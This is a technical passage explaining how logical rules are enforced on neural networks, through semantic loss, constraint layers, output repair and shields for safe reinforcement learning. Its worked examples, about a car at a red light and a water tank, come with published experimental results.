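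The penalty never reduced compliance when the formula was correct, and it lowered accuracy only slightly. However, only two of the 18 tasks reached 100% compliance after rounding, and both had been at 99% or more without the penalty. On the road scenes, about one prediction in five still broke the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 1 on every task, so tuning the weight for each one might have improved some of these results. A constraint layer tested on the same tasks produced no violations.

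### Why violations remain

The trained network predicts without the rule, so an engineer can delete the circuit to save memory. Marconato and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method. Whether the network obeys the rule then depends entirely on what it has learned.

The loss also cannot reach zero in an ordinary network. The usual output function, the sigmoid, gives each symbol a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so every world has some probability, including those that break the rule. Training can make the total probability of the rule-breaking worlds very small, but it can't make it zero, except through rounding.

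How small the total becomes depends on a compromise with the rest of the training. Suppose that a car learns from recordings of human drivers, and that the drivers ran the light in 10% of the scenes with a red light. Let p be the probability that the network gives to stopping in these scenes, and assume that it recognises the red light with certainty. The average loss for imitating the drivers is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p), and the semantic loss with weight w adds −w ln p. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives the probability of driving on:

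1 − p = 0.1 / (1 + w)

With no penalty, the network copies the drivers' 10% violation rate. A penalty weight of 1 halves this to 5% and a weight of 9 reduces it to 1%, but no finite weight brings it to zero. Ahmed and colleagues have a similar result for networks that generate objects from imperfect examples. Under idealised assumptions, invalid objects disappear as the weight goes to infinity. Some training methods raise the weight automatically. Sinha and colleagues describe primal-dual training, which gives each rule its own weight and adjusts the weights during training to reduce violations.

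A higher weight can be worth using despite its drawbacks. *Neuro-Symbolic Predictive Process Monitoring* (2025) added a logic loss to networks that predict how a sequence of events will continue. Compliance stayed close to perfect over a wide range of weights, even when the training data contained errors, but the predictions resembled real sequences less closely. On one dataset about sepsis patients, with 10% noise and one of the training strategies, similarity was 74% without the logic loss, 73% with the lowest weight and 52% with the highest.

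*Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) reports the same conflict for networks that imitate demonstrated movements. The loss for breaking the rule and the loss for departing from the demonstration could not both reach zero, and slight violations of the rule could remain. Proving that the loss function matches the rule therefore doesn't prove that the trained network follows it.

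A heavy penalty can also teach a network to avoid the situation the rule covers. Ahmed and colleagues trained a generator to draw Super Mario Bros. levels, with rules such as "if this tile is the top left of a pipe, the tile below is part of the pipe's body". When the penalty's weight was too large, the generator satisfied the rules by drawing levels without pipes. They solved this by first training the generator without the penalty and then gradually increasing the weight. The share of valid levels rose from 47.6% to 83.2%, while the average number of pipe tiles fell from 7.8 to 6.4.

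The conflict is worst when the rule is wrong. For one task, a small language model wrote a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid answers. When Bortolotti and colleagues used this formula as a penalty, compliance with the true rule fell from 66% to 42%, because the labels and the penalty trained the network toward different answers. Formulas that were too permissive did much less harm.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, analyse the compromise in theory. A penalty steers training away from networks that contradict the rule, which narrows the gap between performance on training data and on new data. However, it also biases training towards a network that makes few violations over one that makes the best predictions. Applying the rule at prediction time corrects violations directly, and the paper gives conditions under which this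 correction makes up for the bias.

### What a small loss does imply

A low semantic loss is still informative. For a single input, the probability that a randomly drawn output satisfies the rule is e^(−L), so the probability of a violation is 1 − e^(−L). Averaging over many inputs gives a bound, because the curve 1 − e^(−L) flattens as L grows:

mean violation rate ≤ 1 − e^(−mean loss)

If the mean loss is 0.01, at most about 1% of outputs break the rule. This bound holds only if the loss uses natural logarithms and an exact count, and outputs are drawn at random from the same independent probabilities used to compute the loss. It covers only violations among the system's own symbols.

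*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) objects that a semantic loss of 0.31 doesn't show whether a network is doing well or badly relative to the data. The bound partly answers this by converting 0.31 into a violation rate of at most 27%, but it doesn't compare that rate with how often the data break the rule. A program can measure compliance more directly by checking the network's actual decisions.

The bound also holds only for the mix of situations in the test set. Suppose 1% of the test scenes are at night, and the loss is 1 in each of these and almost zero by day. The mean is still 0.01, but the car breaks the rule 63% of the time at night. If it later does half its driving at night, it will break the rule about 32% of the time overall.

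Most systems set every symbol with a probability above 0.5 to true and the rest to false, rather than drawing outputs at random. The bound does not apply to this procedure. In the earlier example, three outputs each have probability 1/3 and exactly one must be true. A random draw satisfies the rule with probability 0.444, but thresholding at 0.5 sets all three to false and so always breaks it.

The loss in this example is 0.81, high enough to serve as a warning, but the same thing can happen when the loss is tiny. Suppose at least one of twenty outputs must be true, and the network gives each of them probability 0.49. A random draw breaks the rule only if all twenty come out false, which has probability 0.51^20, or about 1.4 in a million. But thresholding breaks the rule every time, because it sets all twenty to false.

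A small enough loss does exclude this. Thresholding selects the most probable world, which has a probability of at least 1/2^n when there are n symbols. If the total probability of all violations is below 1/2^n, the selected world must satisfy the rule. This limit is one in eight for three symbols and about one in a million for twenty, halving with each added symbol.

The simple fuzzy penalty for "a implies b" behaves in the opposite way. It is zero whenever p_a is no greater than p_b. If both are 0.5, for instance, the penalty is zero, but drawing a and b independently at random would break the rule a quarter of the time. Thresholding both outputs at the same value, however, can never make a true and b false when p_a is no greater than p_b. So for this one kind of rule, a zero penalty on an input ensures that the thresholded output obeys the rule.

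## Can a network be built so that its output cannot break the rule?

A training penalty leaves every world with some probability, so an engineer who wants to rule out violations has to change the output layer. The semantic probabilistic layer (Ahmed et al., 2022) assigns one probability to each whole world and makes it zero for every world that breaks the rule.

### How the layer produces an exact zero

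For an input x and a possible output y, the layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

The calculation has four steps:

1. A circuit q gives each world a probability without regard to the rule. The neural network turns the image into a list of features, and a small extra network, the gating function, turns the features into the circuit's weights. The circuit keeps the same shape for every image.
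2. A second circuit c is the compiled rule. It has no adjustable weights, and its value is 1 for a world that satisfies the rule and 0 for any other world.
3. The layer multiplies the two circuits.
4. The layer adds up the product over all worlds to get Z(x), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one.

If q treats the three symbols of the stopping rule as independent, it reproduces the eight-row table, and Z is the weighted model count, 0.724. The world with a red light, no pedestrian and a car that drives on has probability 0.216 × 0 / 0.724 = 0. If the car stops instead, the probability is 0.504 / 0.724, or 0.696. Training can change the 0.216 and the 0.724 but not the 0, because c has no trainable parameters.

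The guarantee covers whole worlds, so a program has to sample a world from the distribution or take the most probable one. Thresholding each symbol at 0.5 can break the rule even after the division.

Training uses the ordinary loss for a labelled example, minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct output y*:

−log p(y* | x) = −log q(y* | x) + log Z(x)

With independent symbols, the last term is the negative of the semantic loss. The layer therefore trains the network to rank the correct answer above other valid answers, but does not separately reward it for keeping probability away from invalid ones. Removing such a layer after training can bring violations back. On Warcraft maps, a network trained with *Casper*, a newer constraint layer, and then run without it produced valid paths 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a network that never had the layer.

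### What the two circuits must share

Adding up the product world by world would take too long for any large rule, so both circuits have to be smooth, decomposable and compatible with each other. Compatibility means that when a multiplication in q and a multiplication in c cover the same symbols, they split those symbols into the same groups.

Suppose that both circuits split the stopping rule's symbols into {P, R} and {S}. The product is then

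q₁(P, R) × q₂(S) × c₁(P, R) × c₂(S) = [q₁(P, R) × c₁(P, R)] × [q₂(S) × c₂(S)]

A program can sum each bracket separately. If c split the symbols into {P} and {R, S}, R would be grouped with P in q but with S in c, and the product would not separate. For compatible circuits, Ahmed and colleagues prove that computing the layer's probabilities takes time at most proportional to the size of q times the size of c.

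Compiling the rule first and building q on the same tree of symbols makes the circuits compatible. A simpler way is to make q a weighted average of several distributions that each treat all symbols as independent. This mixture is compatible with any smooth and decomposable rule circuit, and it can express patterns that a single independent distribution cannot, such as two symbols that usually appear together.

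Finding the most probable output exactly also requires determinism, which the mixture lacks, so the layer uses a fast approximation that replaces some of the sums with maxima. The result may not be the most probable valid output, but it always satisfies the rule.

The layer also has a single-circuit version, in which the network puts weights directly on the branches of the compiled rule. For S ∨ (¬S ∧ ¬P ∧ ¬R), it might give the first branch 0.967 and the second 0.033. Every path through the circuit leads to a valid world, so nothing needs to be multiplied by zero. But a small rule has few branches and therefore few weights to learn, so Ahmed and colleagues add copies of parts of the circuit.

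### How well the layer predicts

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the grid paths and sushi rankings from the semantic loss experiments, and on lowest-cost paths across 12×12 Warcraft maps. All methods for a task used the same underlying network:

| Task | Measure | No rule | Semantic loss | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | valid | 7.0% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Grid paths | fully correct | 5.6% | 28.5% | 37.6% |
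| Sushi rankings | valid | 2.7% | 69.8% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | fully correct | 1.0% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Warcraft paths | valid | 56.9% | 61.2% | 100% |
| Warcraft paths | fully correct | 55.0% | 59.4% | 78.2% |

The 75.2% for grid paths is higher than the 69.9% that other papers report for the semantic loss on this task. The 100% figures follow from the proof, so the experiments mainly test accuracy. The layer had the highest share of fully correct outputs on all three tasks. On Warcraft, it got 96.3% of individual map squares right, slightly below the 97.7% for the other two methods. A network without the layer can get nearly every square right and still leave a gap in the path.

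Another experiment compared the new layer with an earlier constraint layer that was built for hierarchical labels and also guarantees compliance. In such a hierarchy, a rule might require that anything labelled "cat" also be labelled "animal". The twelve datasets cover gene functions, medical images, microscopic algae and emails, and have between 56 and 4,130 labels. The new layer produced more fully correct outputs on eleven datasets and about the same number on the twelfth. The share of fully correct outputs rose from 48.2% to 58.7% for algae, but it stayed below 8% on the eight gene datasets even with the new layer.

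Much of the benefit may come from applying the rule at prediction time. *Casper* reports that 78.3% of paths on 12×12 maps were optimal when its layer was added to an already trained network, compared with 78.7% when the network was trained with the layer. This helps a company that wants to keep its existing model.

### Other designs and the rules they accept

The semantic probabilistic layer accepts any propositional formula whose circuit is small enough to use. Other designs accept different kinds of rules.

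DeepProbLog accepts logic programs, whose rules can contain variables and refer to themselves. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) describes it as a pipeline in which networks handle perception and logic does the rest. For each question, DeepProbLog finds the relevant rules and facts, turns them into a propositional formula, compiles the formula into a circuit and evaluates the circuit with the networks' probabilities. A program for the car would have two rules, "stop if there is a pedestrian" and "stop if there is a red light". The probability of stopping is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92.

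This calculation doesn't use a learned policy. In a logic program, a conclusion is true only if some rule derives it, so the rule "if there is a hazard, stop" becomes "stop if and only if there is a hazard". This suits tasks where the rules determine the answer, such as adding digits. But a driving policy has to choose among many permitted actions, so the rule must exclude some actions and leave the policy to choose among the rest.

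*To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* compares DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer on synthetic data from a random ontology with ten categories and five relations. Across four datasets, a plain network's predictions were consistent with the ontology at most 31% of the time. The semantic loss reached at least 97.8%, DeepProbLog 99.8% and the layer 100%. The layer also had the most fully correct predictions (22% to 50%), compared with 6% to 31% for the semantic loss and at most about 5% for DeepProbLog. DeepProbLog may have been at a disadvantage because ontology rules are hard to translate into a logic program.

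*MultiplexNet* (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2021) can also handle numbers. It expresses the rule as a list of alternatives and gives the network one output branch for each. Every branch transforms the raw output so that its alternative must hold. For "x is at least 2 or at most −2", one branch makes the raw number non-negative and adds 2, and the other makes it non-positive and subtracts 2. The network learns which branch to use. The rules can combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", so they could cover a speed limit or a minimum distance. The weakness is that the list can be very long. Ahmed and colleagues note that their path-finding rules would need trillions of alternatives.

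CCN, an older layer, accepts only rules whose conclusion is that some label is present. That excludes most of the rules in ROAD-R, the dataset of road scenes, where 214 of the 243 rules forbid two labels from appearing together. Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues extended CCN to full propositional logic in *CCN+*, which applies a series of inference rules in the output layer and adapts the training loss to match. They tested it on 19 real datasets, including one for autonomous driving, and report better results than both unconstrained networks and the best earlier methods.

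### Repairing predictions about road scenes

A separate program can also repair the network's output without changing the network. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia and colleagues did this with a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies every clause marked as hard and as many of the remaining, soft clauses as possible. The 243 rules were hard clauses, and the network's 41 predicted labels were soft ones. The solver can handle any propositional formula and needs no access to the network's internals. Finding the smallest repair is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, but here each repair took about a millisecond or less.

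The rules allow only 4,985,868 of the roughly 2.2 trillion combinations of labels, or about one in 440,000. Accuracy depended on which valid combination the solver chose. When it changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell slightly for all six models. Giunchiglia and colleagues then penalized changes to a label more heavily if the model was usually right about it and confident in that case. With these penalties, the solver's changes no longer reduced accuracy.

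Repair didn't raise accuracy much either. The best model's detection score was 30.78 out of 100 without the rules, 31.78 with a fuzzy penalty in training, and 31.81 with both the penalty and the repair. The penalty didn't significantly change the number of violations, but the repair removed all of them.

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) turned this line of work into a software package. An engineer writes one rule per line in a text file, as a propositional clause or a linear inequality, and the package builds a constraint layer that enforces the rules. Training with such a layer raised the score on ROAD-R from 0.288 to 0.303, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also improved predictions of gene functions and the quality of synthetic tables. A typical rule for the tables was that a patient's maximum haemoglobin can't be lower than the minimum.

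### Which symbol gives way?

Any method that enforces a rule has to decide what to change when the network's output breaks the rule. Suppose the policy gives stopping a probability of only 0.3, while the perception network still gives a red light 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. Thresholding yields "red light, no pedestrian, drive on", which violates the rule. Changing either S (stop) to true or R (red light) to false would fix the violation.

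A solver that counts changes scores both repairs equally, but one that weights changes by confidence keeps the red light and stops the car, because 0.9 is further from the threshold than 0.3. The semantic probabilistic layer also selects "red light, no pedestrian, stop" as the most probable valid world.

In *Casper*, the output depends on the order in which the layer processes the symbols, which the engineer chooses. The layer keeps the network's preferred value for each symbol unless the rule and the earlier decisions exclude it. With the order P, R, S, the layer keeps R (the red light) true, and the car stops. With the order S, P, R, the layer fixes the decision to drive on first and then has to set R to false. Both outputs satisfy the rule, but in the second the car runs a red light that its perception network had detected with 90% confidence.

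The semantic probabilistic layer has a milder form of the same problem. In the original example, conditioning on the rule raises the probability of stopping from 0.7 to 0.967, but it also lowers the probability of a red light from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.724 = 0.870, even though the car's plans have no effect on the colour of the light. This happens because the layer removes the worlds in which the car drives on despite a hazard, which makes hazards less probable among the worlds that remain.

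An alternative is to fix perception and restrict only the action. For each combination of P and R, the layer keeps the probability from the perception network and applies the rule to S alone:

p(P, R, S) = p(P, R) × π(S) × c(P, R, S) / Z(P, R)

Here π is the policy, and Z(P, R) adds up π(S) × c(P, R, S) over the two values of S. If there is a hazard, the car stops with certainty. If there is none, which has probability 0.08, the policy decides. The two approaches differ most when the policy rarely stops:

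| Policy's probability of stopping | Red light, all symbols conditioned | Driving on, all symbols conditioned | Driving on, only action restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.870 | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| 0.3 | 0.758 | 0.157 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 0.101 | 0.888 | 0.079 |

In the last row, conditioning everything on the rule makes the car almost always drive on and the symbols usually show a clear road. If the layer restricts only the action, the probability of a red light stays at 0.9, and the car drives on at most 8% of the time, whatever the policy does. Restricting only the action is clearly better for a rule about how to act.

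The semantic probabilistic layer can work this way without changing its theory. Ahmed and colleagues allow the rule to mention given inputs as well as outputs, and in their grid task the available edges were given. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* tests a similar split, in which the categories of objects come from background knowledge and the network predicts only the relations between them. The layer still reached 100% consistency. With the semantic loss, consistency stayed between 68% and 79% on three of the four datasets, about the same as with a plain network.

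For other rules, changing the perceived symbols is correct. "A traffic light cannot be red and green at once" describes the world, so strong evidence for green should lower the probability of red. The ROAD-R rules also describe the world. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out rules like "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians don't always follow them. A car needs both kinds of rules. It could first condition its perception on the descriptive rules, then hold the result fixed while applying the rules about action.

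### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers the formula as written. An example formula in *PiShield* is meant to require every traffic light to have exactly one colour. All four of its clauses begin with "not a traffic light or ...", so if the traffic-light symbol is false, an output with both red and green true satisfies every clause. Rules can also be missing. Giunchiglia and colleagues wanted to require that nothing moves towards and away from the car at once, but they dropped this rule because some human labels in the dataset broke it by mistake.

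The guarantee also covers only the layer's output. In *CircuitSynth* (2026), which generates synthetic data, a circuit picks a combination of properties that satisfies the rules, and a language model writes text describing it. The circuit can't pick a forbidden combination, but that alone doesn't ensure that the text describes the chosen one correctly.

If the rules contradict each other, no valid output exists. Every world gets the value 0, so Z is 0 and the division is undefined. *Casper* checks for this during compilation and reports it. Rules that conflict only in some situations are harder to find. Suppose an engineer adds "do not stop inside a junction" to the stopping rule. Both rules can hold on a clear road, so the check finds no contradiction, but a car that detects a red light from inside a junction has no permitted action.

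The result then depends on the design. If the layer restricts only the action, Z(P, R) is 0, and the system needs a fallback, such as a ranking of the rules. If the layer conditions all the symbols, it gives a valid output by assigning probability zero to seeing a red light inside a junction. *Casper* would also change one of the perceived symbols, even if they come first in its order, because its compilation step excludes any early choice that leaves a later symbol without a permitted value. The failure is harder to notice in these two designs because the system keeps running and every output satisfies the rules.

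Finally, a valid output can still be wrong. More than a fifth of the semantic probabilistic layer's Warcraft paths differed from the correct one, although Ahmed and colleagues report that the differing paths had nearly the same cost. On larger 30×30 maps, all of *Casper*'s paths were valid but only 12.1% were optimal, compared with 5.1% for the same kind of network without the layer.

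## Can logical shields keep an agent safe as it acts over time?

A constraint layer applies to one output at a time. A self-driving car makes several decisions a second, and each one changes the situation it faces next. It can follow every rule for several steps and still end up in a position where every available action breaks one.

Most research on shields concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less.

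A reinforcement learning agent learns what an action does by trying it. A car that learns to avoid pedestrians only from a penalty for hitting them must hit some before it learns. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) lists three remedies: engineers can build safety into the reward, set a limit on a separate measure of unsafe behavior, or block unsafe actions at run time. Shields take the third approach, both during training and afterwards.

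### Planning ahead with a model of the environment

Suppose a car drives along a road divided into cells. At each step it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. It is travelling at speed 3, six cells from a red light. If it accelerates to 4, it ends the step two cells short of the light and has broken no rule. But on the next step it can slow only to 3, which takes it past the light. A shield that checks only the next step would have allowed the acceleration.

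A classical shield blocks it because the program that builds the shield works backwards from the violation. In the procedure Könighofer and colleagues describe, the program starts with the set of unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, whatever the agent does. It repeats this until there are no more states to add. From each remaining state, at least one action keeps the agent outside the set however the environment behaves, and the shield allows exactly those actions. In the example, "two cells away at speed 4" joins the set in the first round, so the shield blocks acceleration six cells from the light.

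This calculation needs a model of the environment as well as a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* illustrates both with a 100-litre hot water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inflow valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. In the model, an open valve adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out. A program used the rule and the model to build a game with 602 states and derive a shield from it. The shield never opens the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could add another 6 litres. The model leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn but the shield doesn't need.

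The paper proves that such a shield enforces the rule and blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then produce a violation. In its experiments with grid worlds, a simulated car, an Atari game and the tank, the shielded agents broke no rules and performed at least as well as unshielded ones. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. If it replaces actions, the agent may never learn to avoid the forbidden ones, so the shield has to stay on after training.

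Both proofs depend on the model being accurate. If the real valve sometimes lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the tank to 102. The construction excludes such cases by counting any departure from the model as a win for the agent.

### Weighing actions by their safety

The probabilistic shield of Yang and colleagues, which multiplies each action's probability by its safety and then rescales, works without a full model of the environment. Its safety rules are a program in ProbLog, a language for logic programs with probabilities. From these rules and the perception network's outputs, a compiled circuit computes P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. Averaging over the actions gives the safety of the whole policy π:

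P_π(safe | s) = Σ P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s)

In symbols, the shielded policy π⁺ is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

An action therefore gains probability if it is safer than the policy's average and loses probability if it is less safe.

Take a simplified version of the paper's example. A policy accelerates with probability 0.5. The perception network puts the chance of an obstacle ahead at 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Every other action is safe. The calculation runs as follows:

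1. Accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.
2. The policy as a whole is safe with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64.
3. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.5 × 0.28 / 0.64 = 0.219, and the other actions together rise to 0.781.
4. The shielded policy is safe with probability 0.219 × 0.28 + 0.781 = 0.84.

The risk of a crash falls from 36% to 16%. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't guarantee a safe drive, because the car still accelerates towards a probable obstacle more than one time in five. A classical shield that accepts no risk would block the car from accelerating here.

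The paper's first proposition is that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. Let X be the safety of an action drawn from the original policy. The original policy's safety is E[X], and the shielded policy's is E[X²] / E[X], which is at least as large because E[X²] is never smaller than E[X]². The difference in safety is the variance of X divided by its mean, which in the example is 0.1296 / 0.64, or about 0.20.

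This form also shows that the shield has no effect when all the available actions are equally dangerous, because the variance is then zero and the policy stays as it was. The car two cells from the red light is in this situation. If its perception network gives the red light probability 0.9, accelerating, holding speed and braking are each 10% safe, so the shield leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the network were certain of the red light, the formula would divide by zero. The proposition compares safety as the program calculates it, so its guarantee applies to the program's symbols and covers only a single decision.

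### Training through the shield

A shield that rejects actions can interfere with learning. The agent draws actions from its policy until the shield accepts one, and a standard training update then treats the accepted action as if it came straight from the unfiltered policy. Yang and colleagues point out that this mismatch can leave the agent with an inferior policy even if the shield has perfect information. Their shield is a differentiable formula, so training can adjust the original policy through it.

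They use a policy gradient method, which changes the network's parameters to make actions with high returns more probable. The parameters move in the direction

E[Σ Ψₜ ∇log π⁺(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇log P_π⁺(safe | sₜ)]

where Ψₜ is an estimate of the return and α is a weight that the engineer picks. (The paper prints a minus sign before α, but the sign has to be plus if training maximises the return.) The first term, the shielded policy gradient, rewards actions that pay off after the shield has acted. By itself it can reinforce a dangerous habit, because the car in the example still accelerates 22% of the time and may collect a good reward when it gets away with it. The second term, the safety gradient, counters this by reducing the semantic loss of the shielded policy, here −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. It can't do so by making the perception network less sensitive to obstacles, since Yang and colleagues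 trained their perception networks beforehand and then froze them.

The second proposition states that this training converges to an optimal policy if safety information is perfect in every state, meaning that each action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe. The shielded policy then never takes an unsafe action and the semantic loss is zero, so training reduces to an ordinary policy gradient, to which the standard theory applies. Perfect safety information is a stronger assumption than perfect sensors. In the example, even if the obstacle were detected with certainty, accelerating would have only a 10% chance of being safe. The standard theory also guarantees only a locally optimal policy when the policy is a neural network.

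### Results in three games

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three simple environments. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a grid and has to avoid stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires are ghosts that move. In Car Racing, the car has to keep off the grass. Each environment had an easier and a harder version, and each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The comparison included an unshielded agent trained with PPO, a standard policy gradient algorithm, and an agent with a rejecting shield. The "noisy" sensors were neural networks with more than 99% accuracy. The table gives the violations that accumulated over training, scaled separately for each task:

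| Task | No shield | Rejecting, noisy sensors | Probabilistic, noisy sensors | Rejecting, perfect sensors | Probabilistic, perfect sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
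| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

With noisy sensors, the paper reports 51.3% fewer violations than PPO and 24.5% fewer than the rejecting shield, with slightly higher returns than both. These percentages look more like differences between the scaled counts than relative reductions. Averaging the table's rows gives relative reductions of 58% compared with PPO and 41% compared with the rejecting shield.

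Perfect sensors made almost no difference to the probabilistic shield, whose average violation was 0.34 with them and 0.33 without. Most of the remaining violations therefore can't be due to misperception. The shields lacked a model of how the environment changes. They cut violations to zero or nearly zero only in the version of Stars where the fires stay still and the agent always moves where it intends.

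In Car Racing, the clearest case, the shield's sensors detect grass ahead, left and right, but not the car's speed or the track's friction. With perfect sensors, the rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield at all, by the paper's calculation. Yang and colleagues explain that when sensors are insufficient, an agent has to act a little unsafely to learn how the car slides, and a strict shield prevents this. Loosening the shield supports their explanation, since violations fell to 0.47 and 0.45 on the two tracks when the rejecting shield let any action through with probability 0.5.

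A heavier penalty did not make up for the lack of this knowledge. On the curlier track with noisy sensors, raising the penalty weight α from 0.5 to 5 increased violations from 0.17 to 0.77 and cut the return from 0.74 to 0.21. Looking further ahead did help in Pacman, where violations fell from 0.82 when the shield checked one step to 0.65 for two steps and 0.57 for three, although each extra step makes the circuit much larger.

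### Learning the safety of whole manoeuvres

An agent can also learn the long-term risk from experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* applies the same reweighting to options, which are short programs of action such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The safety of an option o is the expected product of the safety of its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[∏ P(safe | sₜ, aₜ)]

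An option with twenty steps, each 99% safe, has a safety of only 0.82. If a road is clear for nine steps but pedestrians block it at the tenth, a one-step shield detects no danger until the agent is next to them, while the option's safety is already zero at the start.

The agent estimates this product with a second network, called a critic. After each step, it moves the critic's estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the critic's estimate for the state it has reached, or towards the safety of that step alone if the option has finished. The logic program supplies the safety of each step, while the agent learns the consequences from experience. The paper proves that the exact version of this calculation has a single solution, and that repeating it finds the solution in at most N rounds if no option lasts longer than N steps. The proof does not bound the error of a critic trained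 on samples.

The experiments also included the main rival to shielding, constrained reinforcement learning. This approach gives each violation a cost and looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected cost stays below a limit d. A Lagrangian method does this by maximising

return − λ × (cost − d)

and raising λ for as long as the cost is above the limit. Its advantage is how little it needs: a signal whenever the agent breaks a rule, with no model and no shield at run time. But the signal comes after the violation, and the limit applies to an average. If an episode ends at the first violation, a limit of 0.05 accepts one in about every twenty episodes. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledge that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice, but note that they cannot provably guarantee safety at any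 given time.

The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated town, with ten random seeds for each method. On the larger map, pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours, and a military zone is always off limits. An option shield whose critic learned during training had 83% fewer violations there than the Lagrangian agent, and one with a critic trained beforehand had almost none. On a smaller map, where the agent involuntarily repeats its previous action 30% of the time, the two shields had 80% and 99% fewer violations than the Lagrangian agent, and 75% and 98% fewer than a one-step shield. The one-step shield had few violations on the larger map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal.

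The Lagrangian agent also showed a tradeoff between safety and usefulness. In tuning runs on the larger map, one setting produced 206 violations and never reached the goal, while the setting chosen for the comparison reached the goal but produced 773 violations. Simply subtracting a penalty from the reward did worse, as the agent never reached the goal with any of the six penalties tried.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* studies the option shield under favourable conditions. It assumes correct rules and noise-free sensors, and people defined the options in advance. A pretrained critic also needs earlier experience of the map, including its dangerous parts.

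### What a full model buys

If an engineer has a complete model and tolerates no risk, checking one action at a time is enough to keep the whole run safe, because the backward calculation has already accounted for what can happen later. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, restate this older result in two parts: the shield makes every policy safe, and it leaves every policy that was already safe unchanged. With a model, the engineer can also check for dead ends before the agent acts. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) verifies that a shield can produce a safe action in any state, even for rules that depend on the past, such as a ban on driving in loops.

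Zero risk is often unattainable, for instance for a drone that shares the air with erratic aircraft. But a shield that allows some risk can exceed its limit if it doesn't track the risk already taken. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, an agent takes four steps. At each step it can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to disaster with probability 0.1. The total risk must not exceed 10%, so the agent may choose B only once. A shield without memory might check at each step whether choosing B now, and only A afterwards, would stay within 10%. B passes this check every time, so the agent could choose B at all four steps and reach disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

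Even a shield that remembers everything cannot always ensure safety without interfering with acceptable policies. Heck and colleagues prove this with an environment of five states. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless action and a disastrous one. The permitted risk is 50%, so a policy may choose the disastrous action in one room but not in both. A shield observes only the room the agent is in, so it must either allow the disastrous action in both rooms, which is unsafe, or block it in at least one, which interferes with an acceptable policy.

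Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem with a shield that tracks a budget, which is the probability of a violation still allowed. With each action, the agent must also declare in advance how it divides the budget among the possible next states. In the coin-toss example, it could assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages to the permitted 0.5. Each room's budget then determines which actions the shield allows there. The researchers prove that this shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones.

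The same work relaxes the need for a known model. An earlier shield, from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives strict guarantees during and after training, but only if the engineer knows the probabilities that matter for safety. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate these probabilities from recorded or simulated experience. For each one, they compute a range that contains the true value with high confidence, and their shield keeps the risk below the limit for every value in the range. With little data, the ranges are wide and the shield is strict, and more data allows higher returns. In their experiments, shields built on single best estimates sometimes let the risk exceed the limit. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the model with a learned critic, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Its theory covers only deterministic environments.

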